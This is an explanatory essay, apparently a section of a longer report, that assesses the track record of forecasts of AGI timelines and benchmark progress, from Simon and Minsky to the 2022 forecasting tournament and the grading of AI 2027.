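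Yann LeCun also disputes the forecasts. According to 程, he thinks the next five years might at best show that researchers are on the right path. The computer scientist Andrew Ng says he doesn't know when AGI will come and doubts that current benchmarks could detect it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University instead expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work and have good reason to be careful where mistakes have serious consequences. Altman's admission about the software industry supports this view. But their argument is about adoption, and AI companies, which build the tools and want to use them, could automate their own research long before hospitals or banks changed much.

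### What insiders know and what they gain

People at AI companies know things that outsiders don't. An unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and people at the company knew how capable it was before anyone else could. But companies release new models every few months, so most of this advantage is short-lived. Someone who has used next spring's model should be better at forecasting 2027, but probably not much better at forecasting 2035.

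AI companies also have strong reasons to give early dates. OpenAI was planning to list its shares when it launched Astra, and cheaper Chinese models were putting pressure on the valuations of American AI companies, as The Next Web notes in *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Raising or spending hundreds of billions of dollars is easier to justify if AGI is two years away than if it is twenty. Early dates also help with hiring. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, claimed that AGI has arrived but quickly qualified the claim. According to 程, he put the chance of thousands of AI agents building a company like Nvidia by themselves at zero.

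People who have left the companies have less to gain, and their forecasts differ. Kokotajlo expects SAR in 2027. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, said in September 2026 that superintelligence might still take five to ten years. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, though that was before the advances of 2026. Former insiders also no longer see unreleased systems, so their later dates could reflect less information as well as less bias.

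Incentives explain why company leaders give early dates for AGI better than they explain why those dates change. Hassabis predicted AGI in five to ten years in 2025 and in two to three years in October 2026, but he had much the same reasons to promise it soon both times. Competition and the need for money have grown since 2025, but his change of mind is probably at least partly a response to what he has seen. Statements that could work against the speaker's interests also deserve more weight. Amodei and Pachocki asked for tools to slow AI development, which could delay their own companies' products, although a slowdown that applied to everyone might also protect the companies already in the lead.

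## How dated forecasts about AI have turned out

People have been predicting dates for AGI since the 1950s, and quite a few of those dates have passed without it. Since 2022, forecasters have also predicted when AI would reach particular test scores. Many of those predictions can now be checked, and AI mostly reached the scores sooner than forecast. These records don't directly measure how good today's AGI dates are, but they are the closest thing to a track record that exists.

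### When experts judge well

Experts are much better at some kinds of judgement than others, and psychologists have a fair idea why. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, applied this research to AGI dates. Experts do well when they quickly find out whether they were right, face similar cases again and again, and can break a problem into parts. Weather forecasters have all these advantages and AGI forecasters have almost none:

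| Condition | Tomorrow's weather | The date of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Quick feedback | The next day | Years or decades later |
| Repeated cases | Hundreds a year | One |
| Problem divides into parts | Yes: pressure, temperature, wind | Partly: chips, data, methods, and perhaps unknown ideas |
| Experts agree on what they see | Mostly | No |
| Tested models to help | Yes | Few |

Armstrong and Sotala found that only one condition clearly favoured the forecasters, which is that everyone expects some errors. They also argued that the experts' disagreement is a bad sign. If training and experience led people to the right date, experts with similar training should give similar dates, but gaps of fifty years were common.

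Forecasters can improve their predictions by splitting the question into parts, building a model whose assumptions others can check, or making short-term forecasts along the way. The AI Futures Project does all three. Few of the forecasters Armstrong and Sotala studied had done any of them, and some openly relied on their feelings.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress by "grind", which takes a lot of ordinary work, from progress by insight. People can forecast grind fairly well. Computer chips, for example, improved steadily because the successes and failures of thousands of engineers averaged out. Insight is much harder to forecast. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody could sensibly predict when it would be proved. The AI proofs of 2026 make the distinction less clear, because a company that can set 10,000 agents to work on a problem can get some of the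 insight it needs by using more computing power. If that works as well for AI research as it has for mathematics, the date of AGI will depend more on grind than Armstrong and Sotala had reason to expect.

### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala worked from a collection of 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had gathered from writings since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. AI Impacts later used an edited version of the collection to compare AGI researchers' predictions with those of other people.

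Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year. If someone gave a range, he used the middle, and if someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that. For a group of experts, he used the median member's date. Some people had predicted only a system weaker than human-level AI, and about as many had predicted a much stronger one, so he used their dates unchanged. He also had to interpret phrases like "during this century". Another reader could have chosen somewhat different years, so he and Sotala published the data.

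Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular theories about such predictions. The first, which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* called the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Of these, 12 (22%) fell within five years of the person's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over fifty years, about 20% would have fallen within that ten-year window by chance, so there is no sign of the effect.

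The second theory, that AGI is always about twenty years away, fit the predictions better. Of 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 put AGI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The pattern was similar among 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. A date about twenty years off is convenient for a forecaster because it is close enough to make the work seem important and far enough away that the forecaster may have retired by then.

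But someone can honestly say "twenty years" every year. Suppose she thinks AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already waited. The chance that it won't arrive within twenty years is 0.966^20, or about 50%, so her median date is always twenty years ahead. She would have given sixty years without AGI a one-in-eight chance. Seeing those years pass should make her doubt the 3.4%, but the estimate would hardly be absurd. The clustering therefore suggests that many people were guessing, but it doesn't prove that they were wrong to give the dates they did.

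### A misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not sort people into experts and non-experts. A column labelled "expert authority" recorded how each prediction had been reached, but Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read it as recording who had made it. The column marked 62 predictions, exactly the number of experts they had reported. Both agreed that this was an error.

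As a result, Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter counted as non-experts, and the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and at least three others appeared in both groups because they had given reasons for one prediction but not another. The data also seem to include Michie's 1972 poll of 67 people as a single prediction.

Armstrong recounted the predictions by the field of the person who made them. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives his figures:

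| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Forecasts differ a great deal between groups, but that doesn't make any group reliable. AGI researchers gave much the same dates as futurists, and people's views of AGI may have influenced which field they chose. The finding that predicted dates cluster one or two decades ahead still holds, though mainly for the people most enthusiastic about AGI. Armstrong thought AI researchers also preferred such dates, but he called the data "incredibly sparse".

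### Simon, Minsky and other early dates

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made the most often quoted failed prediction. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do within twenty years. Parts of the book had appeared in 1960, so his deadline was 1985 at the latest. People who quote him usually leave out the next part, which says that people would keep an economic advantage in some jobs, such as those involving rough physical surroundings or dealing with others face to face. Like respondents to the AI Impacts surveys, he was predicting what machines would be able to do, not that everyone would be out of work, but he was still wrong by more than forty years.

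Simon had already made narrower predictions with Allen Newell. In 1958 they wrote that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years after the prediction. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, after 38 years. If that result is not important enough to count, the theorem took 68 years, until the famous results of 2026.

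Marvin Minsky's most famous prediction comes from an article by Darrach in *Life* magazine in November 1970. It quoted him as expecting that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell jokes. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him, and there is no recording to settle the matter. Darrach also reported that other researchers thought fifteen years, or 1985, more likely. Minsky's own book *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) is a safer source. He wrote there that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation", which is vaguer but was also too early on any normal reading.

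These quotations have survived because they make good stories, and they give a distorted picture of the field. Half the people in Michie's poll thought human-level AI would take fifty years or more. A fair test needs forecasts collected before anyone knew the results, and the famous quotations were collected afterwards.

Simon had good evidence that machines would get better at the tasks he was studying, but he mistakenly assumed that the other tasks would follow. This seemed reasonable because the programs of his day could already prove theorems in logic and play passable draughts, which are hard for people. Recognising a cup and picking it up, which people find easy, turned out to be much harder to program than algebra.

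In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong describes a later paper with Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that examined five well-known predictions in detail. One was the 1955 proposal that launched AI research, which predicted that ten people would make a significant advance in one summer. The three found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than experts' unaided judgement.

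### The 2022 tournament

Recent forecasters have usually made the opposite mistake. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and could try to change each other's minds. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts.

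In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts forecasting in their own field had given it 8.6%.

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score:

*B* = (*p* − *o*)²

- *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, written as a number from 0 to 1.
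- *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible one scores 1. For the olympiad, the scores are:

| Forecaster | Probability | Brier score | Score if AI had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 | 0.0005 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835 | 0.0074 |
| Someone tossing a coin | 50% | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | 0.25 |

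Both groups did far worse than a coin flip would have. The experts did only slightly better than the superforecasters, although they had thought the result nearly four times as likely.

A reasonable forecast can still get a bad score. If someone correctly gives a 2.3% chance to each of many different events, about one in 43 will happen, and the forecasts for those events will each score 0.955. Ranking forecasters therefore requires scores on many questions.

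The olympiad wasn't the only surprise. The tournament also covered three benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems for school pupils; Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU); and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages.

| Outcome that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
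| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results all came from better language models, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. A forecaster who underestimated those models would have missed all four. The participants were too pessimistic about AI in particular, and too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and the median expert predicted that by 2024 machines would be removing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, sixty times the actual amount.

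### Tests that AI passed early

More recent forecasts from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, fit the same pattern. In late 2025, LEAP asked experts to predict AI's scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030.

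A reader's comment on the institute's article makes this result look less dramatic. The set had only 15 hard problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Four earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. The advance was therefore only a handful of problems, and scores on such a small test can vary a lot from one model to the next. The forecast was still far too low. Todd gives an even higher best score for the end of 2025, 53%, presumably on a different set of problems.

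He also reports on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. These forecasts were higher than most of the panel's. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Forecasts go wrong partly because people tend to expect a benchmark score to rise by the same number of points each year. Scores often rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. Suppose AI scores 2% on a new test and the odds of its solving a problem double every three months. After three months the score is about 4%, and someone who adds two points every three months will predict 14% after a year and a half. The actual score will be 57%. Todd says he made this mistake until late 2025.

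The dates from AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, have a more mixed record. The researchers gave median dates for many separate tasks, and a few of those are now due:

| Task | Median date in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 | A program beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Robots still couldn't in 2022 |
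| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | Language models could by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | About 2050 | AI now solves much harder problems |

The researchers' forecasts were roughly right for poker, somewhat too late for essays and much too late for mathematics, but too early for laundry. Because the errors differ in direction between mental and physical tasks, a forecast for "every task" could be right on average but wrong for almost every individual task.

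The forecasts were furthest off on research mathematics. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about 28 years before 2054, the median date in the 2024 survey by AI Impacts. A researcher who gave that median, and thought the problem equally likely to be solved in any year it remained open, would have put the chance of a solution by September 2026 at about 4%. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027, and calls this "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who did expect such results. Gary Marcus had dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy".

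Forecasters have sometimes overestimated progress, even on benchmarks. *AI 2025*, a forecasting survey open to anyone, asked for predictions of several results by the end of that year. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, was 88%, and the best score was 81%. The forecasters were also optimistic about RE-Bench, which tests AI on research engineering, and expected AI to close most of the gap with the best human performance within the year, according to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). By May a small OpenAI model, o4-mini, had passed the median human expert when given 32 hours for the tasks, though that is well short of the best human performance. The same forecasters underestimated the AI companies' revenue by about half.

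### How AI 2027 compares with events

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it gives month-by-month predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's numbers for 2025 with the actual ones. It expresses each result as a percentage of the predicted pace, so an advance that took 15 months instead of the predicted 10 would score 10/15, or 67%.

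Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that progress was running at about 65% of the forecast pace. In July they added that newer data suggested about 75%, and Todd cites a later range of 70–90%. The figure depends on how one combines the predictions. The average over individual predictions was 75% and the median 84%, but grouping them by category first gave 58–66%, which Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred.

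The scenario has AI companies fully automating their coding at the start of 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of it. It came out in April 2025, so these events were 1.75 and 2.75 years away. Dividing by the pace gives new dates:

| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in the scenario | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 75% | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
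| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |

This assumes the pace stays the same. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in chips and staff to slow, which moved their own version of the 65% dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its value reached $500 billion about four months late. The scenario predicted that AI's score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was only 74.5%. The length of programming task that AI can do grew at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on whether an error in the originally published curve is corrected.

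Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, and some of the grades involved judgement, but they published a spreadsheet with every prediction and gave themselves a lower mark than they could have. They wrote the scenario as the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later than the scenario's, so the 65% figure does not prove that they had been too optimistic overall.

By November 2026 the group's view of the pace had changed again. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is right, the speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. Progress can therefore be behind the scenario on test scores but ahead on the research speed-up, which matters most for the scenario's ending. The speed-up estimate could be wrong by a wide margin, whereas the test scores are public and fairly exact.

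### Which groups came closest

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. In his judgement, superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that whatever they say will happen in six months will probably take six to eighteen.

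In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That did not happen across the software industry. But Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, eighteen months after the forecast.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the tracking website AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five prominent forecasts by September, and only the one about olympiad gold had come true. It marked as wrong Amodei's 90% forecast, Sam Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. It also marked as wrong Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within about five years.

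The two verdicts contradict each other less than they seem to. On the website, a forecast that came true a year late counts the same as one that never will, whereas Todd considers how late it was. The website's five forecasts were also chosen as the "loudest", which are likely to be extreme, and five are far too few for a success rate. Todd's approach is more useful for planning, but he applies it loosely and does not give each group a score.

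Todd also has a stake in this assessment. He argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was quite possible, so he benefits if events show that others were too cautious. He chose which forecasts to discuss and scored them himself. By his own count, three of his five formal forecasts fell within the range he had given and two were much too slow. However, most of the outcomes are public, he reports his own worst miss, and the institute's tournament independently produced the same ranking of superforecasters and experts on AI questions.

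The more serious limitation is that the forecasts were tested over only eighteen months, during which a single trend held. Todd says that by early 2025 AI had started to improve faster than before, and nobody could tell whether this would last. He guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Someone who always expects fast progress would look accurate in any such period, so the results cannot separate forecasters who understood why AI was speeding up from those who merely hoped it would.

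### Why the economy has changed less than the test scores

Most forecasters, including Todd, were about right in expecting AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now. However, people underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. Any AGI forecast that depends on economic change has to account for this difference.

AI revenue and use at work have grown faster than some forecasters expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two had already passed $100 billion by July. Most of the LEAP panel thought AI would assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. The median expert in the survey by Murphy and colleagues expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, and reaching that from 5.7% would take growth of about 26% a year. But $100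 billion is only about a third of one percent of American GDP, and much of the revenue comes from abroad.

Simple arithmetic explains part of the delay. If AI makes a fraction *f* of a job *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If an analyst spends 40% of her time writing code and AI makes that ten times as fast, she gets through her work only 1.56 times as fast. Even if the code took no time, the figure would be 1.67. She spends the rest of her time in meetings, finding out what the client wants and checking the results, and she may need to do more checking. The radiologists in Hinton's forecast are a similar case. Programs became good at finding particular problems in particular kinds of scan, but a radiologist also deals with unusual cases, talks to other doctors and takes responsibility for the diagnosis.

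Employers also have to reorganise before they gain much. American factories took decades to benefit from electricity, partly because owners at first just replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory floor. Sarma and colleagues think capable AI systems might help with their own introduction, which could shorten the delay. An AI that could do entire jobs would also avoid the analyst's bottleneck, so effects on output could grow suddenly after years of being small. Small economic effects are therefore weak evidence that AGI is far away.

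### Whether accuracy on tests carries over to AGI

The 2022 tournament gives some reason for caution about moving a group's AGI date earlier by the same proportion that its forecasts of test scores have been too late. The institute checked whether people who had been more accurate on the 38 settled questions held different views about long-term risks, such as human extinction by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero.

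This result is about risks and not about AGI dates, and it is also less informative than it sounds. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and superforecasters and experts had almost the same overall accuracy. When a test measures a skill poorly, it hides any link between that skill and something else. Roughly,

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the differences in people's scores that reflects real skill and not luck. If the true correlation were 0.3 and the reliability 0.2 (both invented figures), the observed correlation would be about 0.13. With 169 people, that is too small to tell from zero. So the tournament did not find a link, but it could easily have missed one.

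The institute also found that individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that nothing would change and one that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the median was still only slightly better than assuming no change and no better than assuming the trend would continue. The institute explains that simple rules did well because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. On the AI questions, however, assuming no change would have been very inaccurate.

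Forecasters who extrapolate a trend must also choose which trend to use. Sarma and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of programming task AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, perhaps faster towards the end. Starting from a one-hour task, 28 months of seven-month doublings lead to a 16-hour task. If the doubling time is four months, the same period leads to a 128-hour task, or over three weeks of full-time work. To get a date for AGI from either trend, forecasters still have to decide how long a task AI must manage before it can do every desk job. Experts get no feedback on this sort of judgement.

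More elaborate models have the same weakness. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to a human brain and when somebody could afford it. Her median date was about 2050. According to Sarma and colleagues, later analyses that put newer data into similar models give a date of about 2030. A great advantage of these models is that anyone can see and change their assumptions, but modest changes can move the date by decades, and nobody has independently and systematically tested the best-known ones.

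Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks the settled forecasts needed to judge how far to trust each method. They still find it significant that surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates, and think that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. But the methods are not very independent, because survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers all saw ChatGPT released and the same benchmarks beaten. Their agreement shows that they reacted to the news in the same direction, which would also happen if they all overreacted.

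The recent record is a good reason to move AGI dates somewhat earlier. A forecaster who expected AI to need until 2030 for a programming test that it managed within weeks misjudged how fast AI was improving, and presumably her AGI date rests on the same misjudgment. The underestimates were also large, and forecasters kept making them after the first ones were known.

Simon's mistake is the argument against making a large adjustment. Researchers build benchmarks out of questions with clear answers, and companies train their models to do well on such questions. Under most definitions, AGI depends on the abilities that improve slowest. These may include learning a job over months or handling objects, and few of the settled forecasts concern either. A group's forecasts could be years too late for every mathematics test and still be too early for AGI. A forecaster's record would therefore be better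 evidence about AGI if it included dated predictions about the abilities she expects to come last.

The tournament includes one such test, a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' Brier score will be 0.98 and the experts' 0.83. If he doesn't, the scores will be 0.0001 and 0.008. Even that result will depend on what Bostrom counts as AGI.
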